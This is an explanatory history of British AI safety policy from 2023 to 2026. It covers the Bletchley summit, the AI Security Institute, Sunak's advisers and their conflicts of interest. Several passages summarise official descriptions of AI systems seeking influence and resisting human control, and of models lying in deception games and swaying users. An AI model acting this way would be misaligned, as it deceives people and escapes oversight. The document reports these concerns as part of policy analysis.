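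Its resources also grew. The Indian Express reported that it had about 100 staff in May 2026 and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million that year. The government promised a further £120 million on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT that month and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Many of the people who had worked on AI safety under Sunak were still there or had come back. In August, Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, became the institute's director and Burnikell became its chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Ilott had moved to a senior civil service post in 2025 and in August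 2026 took charge of a new AI Taskforce, also in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This taskforce is separate from the one Hogarth had chaired.

Hogarth's position is less clear. The last term listed for him in DSIT's register ended on 9 December 2025, but the *New York Times* still described him as chair in May 2026, so he had evidently stayed on. In September Leung became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her title implies that there is still a chair, but not that Hogarth still holds the post.

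A recent cyber evaluation shows why a permanent team is useful. The AI Security Institute compared closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Researchers can find such a trend only by testing new models for years, and the result gives ministers a rough idea of how soon an ability that only a few companies have may become available to everyone.

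Measuring the danger of AI does not give the government power to reduce it. In October 2026, Narayan promised stronger protection against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Three years after Sunak announced the institute, Britain had a large and experienced team for testing AI models, but the companies still decided whether to release them.

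## Matt Clifford's preparation of the summit and what it agreed

Sunak chose Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black to prepare the AI safety summit on 10 August 2023. The summit was less than three months away, but the government had not settled the date or the guest list. A law firm's note from that day, Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), lists other open questions: who in government was in charge, what the summit should produce and whether China could come. Clifford therefore had more room to shape the summit than he'd had with the Taskforce, which ministers had already announced when they named him its adviser.

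### An investor and a diplomat

Ministers gave Clifford and Black the single task of bringing leading AI nations, companies and experts to a shared approach to the risks. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* called them "tech and diplomacy experts" but did not assign them separate duties. Black had been Britain's "sherpa" at the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit, and Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) described him as a former senior diplomat.

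Clifford did some work with both companies and governments, although governments would more naturally have been Black's responsibility. On 8 November he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government" during the preparations. He left the hearing for France, where he was to hand over to the negotiators for a later summit.

Both men were there only briefly. Black was on leave from the civil service for a fellowship at Oxford, and Clifford was due back at his firm. When Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked Clifford why he wasn't joining AISI, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He had arrived in DSIT only ten weeks before, and he praised its civil servants for their work with other countries in that time, so not everything the summit agreed should be credited to him.

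### Narrowing the agenda to the frontier

On 4 September, as formal talks began, the UK government published five objectives for the summit. It wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree how to keep working together, identify what AI companies and other organisations should do, find areas for joint research, and show how safe AI could do good.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, UK government officials narrowed the subject further to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as someone using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to act on human values and intentions. Officials wrote that bias, misinformation and mass automation mattered too, but that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with these.

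Clifford gave MPs another reason to concentrate on the frontier. He argued that a small business building a product on someone else's model can't afford to test that model for danger, so the testing has to happen where the model is made. He said anyone building "something unusually powerful" should face "unusual scrutiny", while everyone else could get on with their business. This argument let ministers take extreme risks seriously without giving up the light regulation they had promised in March.

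The term "frontier" came partly from the companies. Four of them launched an industry body in July and defined frontier models as ones that "exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this left out every model already in use. The government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced at the time, so the summit's scope included models that people could already examine, such as GPT-4.

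The programme was broader than the introduction had suggested. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries of the first day's discussions. Four of the roundtables were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and effects on society such as election disruption and inequality.

Clifford told MPs that reports of the government excluding bias were wrong. AISI's researchers had shown guests a model that gave less ambitious advice when it had clues that the user was working class. He was right about the event, but the critics had reason to call the agenda narrow, because officials had written in the introduction that bias was best left to other forums.

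### The discussion paper

The government gave its own account of the dangers in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. Officials stressed that the paper was not government policy. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI.

Officials wrote that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make attacks easier for people with little skill. But they admitted that studies of AI and biological weapons had not yet tested whether a model helped people more than an ordinary web search.

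They described two ways in which humans could lose control. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or does the job better, until taking the decisions back becomes very difficult or risky. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power. In the other, an AI system acts to increase its own influence, either because someone has instructed it to or because it has acquired an unintended goal that more power would help it reach. The system would also have to be able to succeed when people tried to stop it.

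Officials saw early signs of some of the necessary abilities. Language models could keep up a lie in simple deception games, and larger models lied more persuasively. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side, and many moved towards that side. Officials judged these abilities still too weak to pose a significant risk. They called a catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

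The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the body of the paper. In a footnote, officials quoted the experts' statement of 30 May as evidence that many people in the field feared a permanent loss of control. The "overarching risk" they named was instead that people would stop trusting AI and so never enjoy its benefits. Donelan had made much the same argument in April.

### The guests, including China

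Officials limited the summit to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused, and some civil society groups complained that they had been left out. China was the most awkward government to invite, because Britain also wanted to discuss security testing with allies there. Clifford thought China had to attend because it was, by most measures, the second-biggest power in AI.

The organisers solved the problem by holding two meetings on the second day. All delegations, including China's, attended the first day. On the second, Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from every country while Sunak discussed testing with the companies and "like-minded" governments, which did not include China's.

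Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether China had refused to sign up to the testing. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. He and his colleagues had decided early on to discuss testing only with allies, he explained, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, western ones did not serve customers in China, and Britain had no broad security cooperation with Beijing. This is plausible, since Britain is unlikely to have wanted to share its methods for detecting biological or cyber threats. But Clifford hoped China would attend the next summit, which gave him good reason to play down any disagreement.

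Nine AI developers attended Sunak's meeting. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours open models, and an Elon Musk company that Clifford called X.

### Why Clifford wanted to act before 2024

Clifford attributed the timing of the summit to the growing investment in AI, and described the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm". OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and he expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment generally produced more capable models, but even the developers couldn't say in advance what a new model would be able to do. Once released, it would by default be available to almost anyone.

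Clifford presented this as Sunak's own observation, but he had argued much the same in his PoliticsHome article before the summit. He may have helped to supply the reasoning he credited to the prime minister, or he may have learned it in No 10.

Clifford used "safety" to mean two things. The first was what powerful systems can do, who can use them and how far to limit that access. The second was whether a system acts as its user intends. The second alone would not cover misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist plan an attack is acting as its user intends.

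He also told MPs that he rejected the "long-term/short-term dichotomy" in AI risk, because 12 months was a long time in AI and the following year's models might already be very powerful. When Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked him whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, he said it was.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who dismisses catastrophe as science fiction. It is less convincing as a reply to people who wanted ministers to spend more time on bias, because a government still has to choose its priorities even if every risk is near-term. Clifford conceded that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk".

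Near the end of the hearing, Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought this extremely unlikely and also irrelevant, since a person killed by a robot would not care whether it was conscious. He did not expect AI to match human intelligence in every field in the next year or two, but he said some very intelligent people working on AI thought it could happen within the decade. He wanted governments to prepare for that and called the summit "a small step in that direction". He therefore presented the summit as partly about machines as capable as people, though he did not say that such machines might kill everyone.

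### What remained in dispute

Clifford would not describe the negotiations or repeat what anyone said in closed sessions, but he named several questions the delegates had left open. They disagreed about open-source models. Supporters say open release makes AI transparent and stops a few American companies from controlling it. Opponents say nobody can take a dangerous model back after releasing it. The Chinese scientist Yi Zeng chaired a roundtable that recognised both the benefits and this danger.

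Delegates also disagreed about whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety problems. Clifford had just told Clark that he thought bias did count, but he expected "fierce international debate" about it.

Poorer countries worried instead about the concentration of AI development, because only a few companies, in the United States, London and China, could afford to train the largest models. Clifford described this as a division between "AI takers and AI makers" and asked whether such concentration was right if the technology became as powerful as its makers claimed.

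### What governments and companies agreed

Clifford told MPs that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. Recalling this modest aim made the other results look better. He listed four: a joint declaration, an agreement on testing, a scientific report and two more summits.

Governments published the declaration on the first day of the summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, 29 parties in all. Clifford's count of 28 left out the EU, while Reuters included it in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 30.

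The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They said developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. But Clifford acknowledged that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

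Clifford called the testing agreement a "landmark". The nine developers promised to work with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly by itself. Clifford praised this but thought that companies testing their own models would not be enough in future. He thought they lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats, and that competition would push them to release models sooner.

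Governments were to test each model in the form that the public would get. Testers would need only the chatbot if that was all a company planned to offer, but if the company planned to publish the whole model, or to let customers retrain it on their own data, testers would need to test it in that form too. The agreement was not law, so the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", Clifford said.

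He was less forthcoming about the limits of access. He told MPs that the government had "not asked at this stage" for model weights because the tests did not require them. He did not mention the request for weights that, according to *TIME*, the companies had refused. He may not have known about that request, or he may have meant only the agreements then being negotiated.

The companies have only partly kept the promise, since AISI has tested some new models before release but has not always received them.

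The scientific report was easier to deliver. Each government would nominate experts, mostly academics, to summarise what researchers knew about advanced AI. The experts would do no new research and make no recommendations. Clifford cautiously compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had also called for something like the IPCC.

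Bengio agreed to chair the report. Emran Mian of DSIT told MPs that the department had got to know Bengio through the Taskforce's advisory board. Hogarth's choice of advisers therefore helped put a signatory of the extinction statement in charge of the summit's main scientific work. Bengio's panel published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, and France followed in February 2025 with what it called the AI Action Summit. Clifford had told MPs that both countries had accepted the idea of a summit on AI safety but would decide the subject themselves.

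### What happened to extinction in the negotiations

A draft of the declaration leaked two weeks before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) and The National (2023) both quoted from it, so readers can compare some of its wording with the final text.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
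| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weight given to misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
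| Systems whose developers have a special duty | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The final text kept the word "catastrophic" but not "dangerous". Governments also removed the idea that an AI system might try to gain power for itself, which is central to most arguments that AI could cause extinction. A delegate who signed the final version could have taken "issues of control" to mean little more than software that doesn't work as intended.

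The declaration's signatories mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy before they turned to frontier AI, but they also named loss of control as a source of substantial risk. Fortune (2023) therefore drew too sharp a contrast when it read the declaration as recognising AI's immediate effects, as opposed to "more arcane fears" about a rogue artificial general intelligence.

Neither the published quotations from the draft nor the five objectives from September contain the words "extinction" or "existential". British officials had probably settled on "catastrophic" before the last fortnight of talks. They may have expected many governments would not sign anything about the end of humanity, or they may have thought "catastrophic" described what they feared more accurately.

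The word "existential" did appear in the summary of the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister. Participants thought that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. But they thought there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. They also raised the possibility of "a pause" in some aspects of frontier development, which Hogarth had called for in the spring and Sunak never proposed. However, Britain published the summary in its role as the summit's chair, and no country had to sign it. Participants in another roundtable used "existential" to describe AI's threat to democracy and human rights.

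The British government also gave loss of control more weight when it wrote alone. In its closing statement as chair, it recorded that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in ability "particularly pressing". In the discussion paper, officials described AI systems seeking influence in almost the same words that governments had cut from the declaration. British officials were still willing to publish this language in late October, so other governments probably asked for the cut. Clifford was well placed to know which ones, but he told MPs he would not discuss the content of the negotiations.

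## Who else was advising the prime minister, and what his own motives were

In a May 2026 interview with Microsoft president Brad Smith for the Tools and Weapons podcast episode *AI's Mythos Moment*, Sunak said the heads of three AI companies had come to warn him and that he called for an AI safety summit the next day. He did not mention Clifford or Hogarth when explaining where the idea came from. Two people who knew about the meeting had given a journalist a different account of it, and other officials have since described warnings that reached the government months earlier.

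### The meeting of 24 May 2023

The Independent reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak on a Wednesday evening. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, joined them. The government described the purpose as "joint action" on safe and responsible AI, and on how to govern the technology.

TIME later reconstructed the meeting, partly from the two people who knew about it. After photographs in Sunak's private office, the three men and some of their advisers sat down at the cabinet table, opposite Sunak and his officials. They talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to discuss the risks.

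In Sunak's version, the guests had come to talk about the risks themselves. They told him the technology was improving faster than they had expected and would bring new dangers that political leaders would have to deal with during his time in office. He thought it rare for the three rivals to do anything together, and he went away "pretty struck". The next day he told his staff, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a forum for AI like the G7 and G20. The companies would have to attend because they, not governments, had developed the technology.

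Both versions could be partly right. The company heads may have come to warn Sunak and found that he raised the subject first. But if he did raise it himself, something had already worried him before 24 May, and his visitors only strengthened that concern.

The two versions also differ on when Sunak thought of the summit. According to TIME, he invited the company heads that evening to a summit Britain was already planning for November. If so, somebody in government had the idea earlier, and Clifford, who had been advising on the Taskforce for a month, could have contributed to it. In Sunak's account there was no plan until 25 May. TIME's order of events is doubtful, because in the same passage Sunak asks about an extinction statement that came out six days later. The joint statement from the meeting, quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, refers only to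 "possible avenues for international collaboration". This fits Sunak's account slightly better, though officials may have been keeping the summit secret.

Sunak remembered some resistance inside government. Nobody had held such a summit before, and he wanted one within six months. He compared his officials' reaction to the comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which civil servants call an idea "brave" when they think it is unwise. He said President Biden helped by supporting the plan when Sunak visited Washington and by promising to send his vice-president.

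Sunak was still interested in growth after the meeting. On 26 May he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, and they discussed opportunities for the technology industry and Britain's ambition to be a "science and technology superpower", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

Sunak has an interest in how people remember these events. He now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and his account reflects well on the companies that gave the warning and on himself for acting on it overnight. Later in the interview, he praised Anthropic's recent conduct and added, "I would say this, wouldn't I?" But he did not invent the warning after he joined the company, since the statement issued on the day of the meeting already mentioned "existential threats".

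### Earlier warnings

According to *The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the New Statesman, Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Dunn doesn't report the month or what Hassabis said. The briefing may have been the 24 May meeting or a separate conversation. An earlier briefing would help explain why Sunak asked the three company heads about danger.

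Hassabis knew the subject as well as anyone Sunak could have consulted, but he also ran one of the companies that any new rules would affect. He presented AI to ministers as an opportunity as well as a threat. In November 2024 he told Keir Starmer's cabinet that it could speed up government and help the economy grow.

Altman had also met Sunak before May. Dunn writes that in early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of "his own voice", presumably Sunak's. The demonstration would have made fraud and disinformation feel real to a politician, but it had little to do with extinction.

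Shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, who later signed the extinction statement, met Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart and told him that superintelligence carried huge risks. One person at the meeting told Dunn that Hinton was most concerned about persuasion. Hinton pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a crowd to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence could get people to do. A former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario", in which chatbots launched nuclear weapons.

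So ministers and officials were hearing about extreme dangers several months before Clifford's appointment and Hogarth's essay. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and he argues that the AI industry has captured Westminster, which gives him a reason to emphasise the companies' access. But he also reports that the companies disagreed. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government's focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Sunak listened to some companies more than others, so pressure from the industry as a whole can't explain why he turned towards safety.

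### Henry de Zoete and Liam Booth-Smith

Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, had connections in politics and Silicon Valley. He had advised Michael Gove at the Department for Education and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He worked closely with Dominic Cummings in both jobs, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). He then founded a company with backing from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, and Dunn says de Zoete had worked with Altman. Unlike Phillips, who had been a special adviser, de Zoete held a civil service post under Sunak.

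Sources disagree about when de Zoete started. His official UK government biography gives only the year, 2023, and describes him as adviser to the prime minister and deputy prime minister. Dunn says he arrived in Downing Street in 2022, which would put him there before Clifford. De Zoete had been a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board since 2020, so he may have been advising people in No 10 before he had the title. Dunn's sources may also have misremembered the year.

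When he arrived, de Zoete went to Simon Case, the head of the civil service. He told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. Case spoke to Dunn on the record about other matters and may be the source of this story.

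Dunn does not connect that briefing with the 24 May meeting. If it did lead to the meeting, de Zoete helped choose the people who persuaded Sunak. An adviser can have great influence this way without arguing for a policy himself, and the official texts would show only what the visitors said.

Liam Booth-Smith was Sunak's chief of staff from October 2022 to July 2024 and had previously advised him at the Treasury. His job included setting priorities and getting departments to work towards "a limited number of outcomes", according to *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, a biography on the website of the University of Cambridge's Bennett School. While Starmer was prime minister, Sunak told PoliticsHome that a prime minister can push only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system and that AI should be one of them.

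Booth-Smith must have had a say in whether AI became one of those priorities in 2023. His biography doesn't mention the summit or AISI, though he is now Anthropic's head of external affairs and would have good reason to advertise any part he played. For now there is evidence that he had access to Sunak, but not that he influenced him on AI.

It is also unclear who recruited Clifford and Hogarth. The official announcements record that ministers appointed them, but not who suggested them. openDemocracy's hostile article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* says Sunak hired Clifford, but it describes the job as shaping support for British AI companies, which sounds more like Clifford's later work for Labour. De Zoete has invested in more than a hundred start-ups and could easily have known both men through business.

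Sunak's staff may have chosen advisers who already shared their concerns. Hogarth became chair only after Sunak had begun to speak of extreme risks, and anyone considering him for the post could have read his essay. His appointment may have been as much a result of Sunak's turn towards safety as a cause of what followed.

### Who gets the credit

O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, called the summit Sunak's "brainchild". Anthony Seldon and Tom Egerton, in their 2026 biography of Sunak, also give him most of the credit. They describe him as "ferocious in driving AI forward", above all through the summit, in a passage quoted in Eastern Eye's *Historian who analysed seven prime ministers*. Their more than 200 interviews included some with Sunak and many of his former cabinet ministers, as Hunt (2026) points out in *Sunak at Ten*. This means their judgement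 is not independent of Sunak's own account.

De Zoete's biographies give him the leading role. The Oxford Martin School writes that he led Britain's whole approach to AI, including the summit. UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) instead describes Clifford as a key figure in organising the summit and launching the institute that followed.

| Person credited | Summit | AISI | Source's interest |
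|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | The idea, according to Sunak and O’Malley | Seldon and Egerton include it among his achievements | Sunak is defending his record, and his biographers interviewed him |
| De Zoete | "Led" it, according to the Oxford Martin School | "Led" its establishment, according to the UK government | Both have employed or hosted him, and people often help to write their own profiles |
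| Clifford | "Key figure" in organising it, according to UKTN | Also a key figure in its launch | No obvious stake, but the article is about a later adviser |

These claims are compatible if Sunak made the decision, de Zoete ran the work from No 10, and Clifford and Black negotiated with companies and foreign governments. Sunak roughly described this arrangement in 2026, when he thanked an "amazing team" that had visited capitals and companies around the world, without naming its members. Clifford had also credited Sunak with the decision, though as Sunak's representative he was unlikely to claim it for himself.

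None of them says who first thought of a state body to test AI models. Sunak presented the case for independent testing as his own. He wanted technical staff who could keep up with the companies and who worked slightly apart from the rest of government so they could move quickly. He also insisted that the institute must not be a regulator, because companies would be less willing to share their models with one. Any of his advisers or the companies could have given him these arguments. The companies had an obvious interest in an institute without power over them.

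### Sunak's own reasons

Sunak had worked in California and said he was thinking about AI before he became prime minister. Seldon and Egerton trace his creation of DSIT to his time as chancellor, when he noticed that every other G7 country had a separate department for science and technology. He would probably have made AI a priority whoever advised him. But in April 2023, when he was already enthusiastic about technology, he still presented AI mainly as a source of growth, so enthusiasm alone does not explain why he began to talk about extreme danger.

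Sunak's more specific reason was national security. He told Smith that he had not fully appreciated the scale of hostile cyber activity until he became prime minister. He worried less about large banks than about utilities and smaller institutions that were less able to defend themselves. He also wanted the body that tested AI to draw on the knowledge of the security services. This closely fits AISI's early work on cyber attacks and biological weapons, and Sunak would have learned about such threats from his intelligence briefings without Clifford or Hogarth. But he was speaking in 2026, in an interview prompted by an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and he may have given cyber attacks more weight than he had as prime minister.

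Hosting a summit also suited Britain's position. O'Malley thought Sunak wanted to make the country a major player in AI. Dunn argues that he had little choice, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million and Britain had no leading foundation models of its own. It could still bring other countries together. Britain had left the European Union and had no vote on the EU's AI law, and Sunak later contrasted his approach with the EU's hundreds of pages of regulation. DeepMind's headquarters remained in London, which made Hassabis easy to consult and gave Britain a better claim to host the talks. These reasons help explain why Sunak chose to hold a summit, but not why he chose its subject, which could have been growth or public services.

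Some observers thought public alarm had pushed Sunak into acting. Inforrm, a media law blog, carried a comment saying that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" him. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit and connected their mood to the extinction statement. Yet Sunak dates his decision to 25 May, five days before the statement came out. If he is right, the statement made the summit easier to announce but did not give him the idea. General alarm about ChatGPT had been growing since the winter and could have influenced him earlier.

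An election was due by January 2025. The day the summit ended, *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (2023), an article on Politics.co.uk, suggested that the summit had given Sunak a new dividing line with Labour. But AI was not among the five pledges on which he had asked voters to judge him: inflation, growth, the health service, debt and small boats. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought people should take his concern at face value because the summit was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, considered the summit a success but doubted that voters would notice.

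Sunak may have wanted a legacy even if it won him no votes, and if he expected to lose the next election, he had more reason to hurry. This would explain why he insisted on holding the summit within six months. Wanting a legacy fits less well with his decision to invite China, which he discussed with Biden and Biden's senior officials. Leaving China out would have been "the path of least resistance", he said, and few people would have objected. That he risked a row over the guest list suggests he also cared about what the summit could achieve.

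### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Main source and its interest | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company heads alarmed Sunak | Sunak, who now advises Anthropic and Microsoft | His turn towards danger and the timing of the summit | Why he created a permanent testing body |
| No 10 staff brought him the warnings | Dunn, a critic of the industry's influence, who relies mostly on anonymous officials | How the warnings reached the government | Why safety became prominent only in May and June, if de Zoete arrived in 2022 |
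| Clifford, Hogarth and TBI persuaded him | UKTN, which credits only Clifford, and for organising rather than persuading | How the government organised the summit | Why Sunak changed his message before Hogarth took office and TBI published |
| Public alarm | ITPro Today and Inforrm, both outside observers | Why he spoke more openly in June | A decision on 25 May, if that date is right |
| Security threats | Sunak, in an interview largely about cyber attacks | AISI's tests and its links to the security services | His interest in loss of control |
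| Britain's place in the world | O’Malley and Dunn, both journalists judging from outside | The choice of a summit | Why its subject was extreme risk |
| Legacy and the election | Politics.co.uk, a political news site | The hurry | Why he chose a subject few voters cared about |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. Sunak could have been interested in AI from the start, become alarmed when the company heads warned him, and chosen a summit because it suited Britain. Clifford's influence is the hardest to judge because he was already advising the government in May, and none of these sources would record a private conversation between him and Sunak.

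Sunak did not say who arranged the meeting of 24 May, only that the three men "came together to Downing Street to see me". De Zoete is a likely organiser, given Dunn's story about the earlier briefing, but it was possibly Clifford. If either of them set up the meeting, Sunak's account of being persuaded by the company heads would also be evidence of an adviser's influence.

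## Conflicts of interest and the complaint that the agenda was too narrow

Hogarth, Sunak and Clifford have all had ties to Anthropic. Hogarth owned shares in the company when ministers chose him to chair the Taskforce, Sunak became its paid adviser in 2025, and Clifford joined its staff in 2026. Journalists, campaigners and MPs have asked whether ties like these made British policy more favourable to AI companies. Some critics were more worried that a small group of people preoccupied with extinction had distracted ministers from the harm AI was already doing.

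### Hogarth's shares

The Taskforce was going to examine Anthropic's models, and the results could affect the company's value. Hogarth could not credibly oversee that work while he owned part of Anthropic. When ministers announced his appointment on 18 June 2023, the UK government told journalists he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies "building foundation models or foundation model safety tools". It did not name the companies or say how much he had invested.

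Three months later, Hogarth was apparently still selling investments. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked him about possible conflicts, he said he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions", according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to DSIT on 22 September for more information. The department's Permanent Secretary, who had approved the arrangements, replied that Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the agreed measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private. The reply, which UK Parliament published, only summarised the measures, so peers had to rely on the Permanent Secretary's account.

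The UK government eventually named the companies. Four of Hogarth's investments fell within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the AI safety company Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, best known for generating images. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department thought it lay outside the Taskforce's work. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise.

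The fixed price addresses the most obvious worry, that Hogarth might have favoured Anthropic to raise the value of his shares. It protected the public even in the months before he finished selling. It probably also cost him a lot of money. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to the Greek news site Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* ("Revolving doors"). Hogarth could not have foreseen that figure, but he expected AI to advance very quickly and must have thought the shares might rise. His decision to give them up is evidence against a financial motive for taking the post.

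Selling shares doesn't end friendships or change opinions, and Hogarth kept his job at his investment firm, Plural. The weaker part of the government's handling was its secrecy. It could have named the four companies in June 2023 without revealing what his holdings were worth.

### Clifford and the founders of DeepMind

The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, investigated the Taskforce's members before the summit and found that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. They invested again in 2022, when the firm raised £130 million, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Clifford was on sabbatical from the firm while he prepared the summit, but he was still a director. He was therefore negotiating with AI companies on Sunak's behalf while the head of one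 of them was an investor in his firm.

In a longer version of the investigation, The Citizens called Clifford "deep in Google money". This is an exaggeration, because the investors it identified were two individuals, not Google. Hassabis had also invested in Clifford's firm, which did not give Clifford a share in DeepMind's profits. Clifford may still have felt grateful to Hassabis or trusted him more readily. But Hassabis did not need Clifford to reach the prime minister. He had already met Sunak in May, and anyone organising a summit on frontier AI would have invited him.

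The public could not check the rest of Clifford's finances. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists his posts at Entrepreneur First, the summit and the Taskforce. Board members had also disclosed their personal shareholdings to ARIA, which did not publish them.

Ministers were a little more open about Clifford's later work. The terms that the UK government published for one of his appointments required him to stay out of public procurement decisions and try to sell his stake in Faculty. When someone made a freedom of information request about his 2024 review of AI opportunities, the government cited the "comprehensive and robust mitigations" in his contract but refused to disclose the value of his shares.

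### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement for using evidence to do the most good. Some of its members prioritise extinction risks, because a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. The Citizens blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the summit's attention to distant catastrophe. It made its case largely by asking how particular people had got their posts.

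| Person and role in the Taskforce | Documented link | Question The Citizens raised |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, advisory board | Advised Open Philanthropy, a funder within the movement, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer, in 2017 | Did his links to OpenAI and the movement help him? |
| David Krueger, researcher | About $2.3 million from funders within the movement | Why not choose researchers with a different outlook? |
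| Yoshua Bengio, advisory board | Google gave Mila, the institute he founded, $10 million in grants that began in 2016 | Why did Google's money not count against him? |
| Matt Clifford, advisory board vice-chair | DeepMind's founders invested in his firm | Did his links to industry and government help him? |

The financial and employment links in the middle column are factual, but they don't show that anyone changed a policy, and some look worse than they are. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, but The Citizens' list consists of five awards to a university researcher. Such awards usually pay for students, staff and computing, not a private income.

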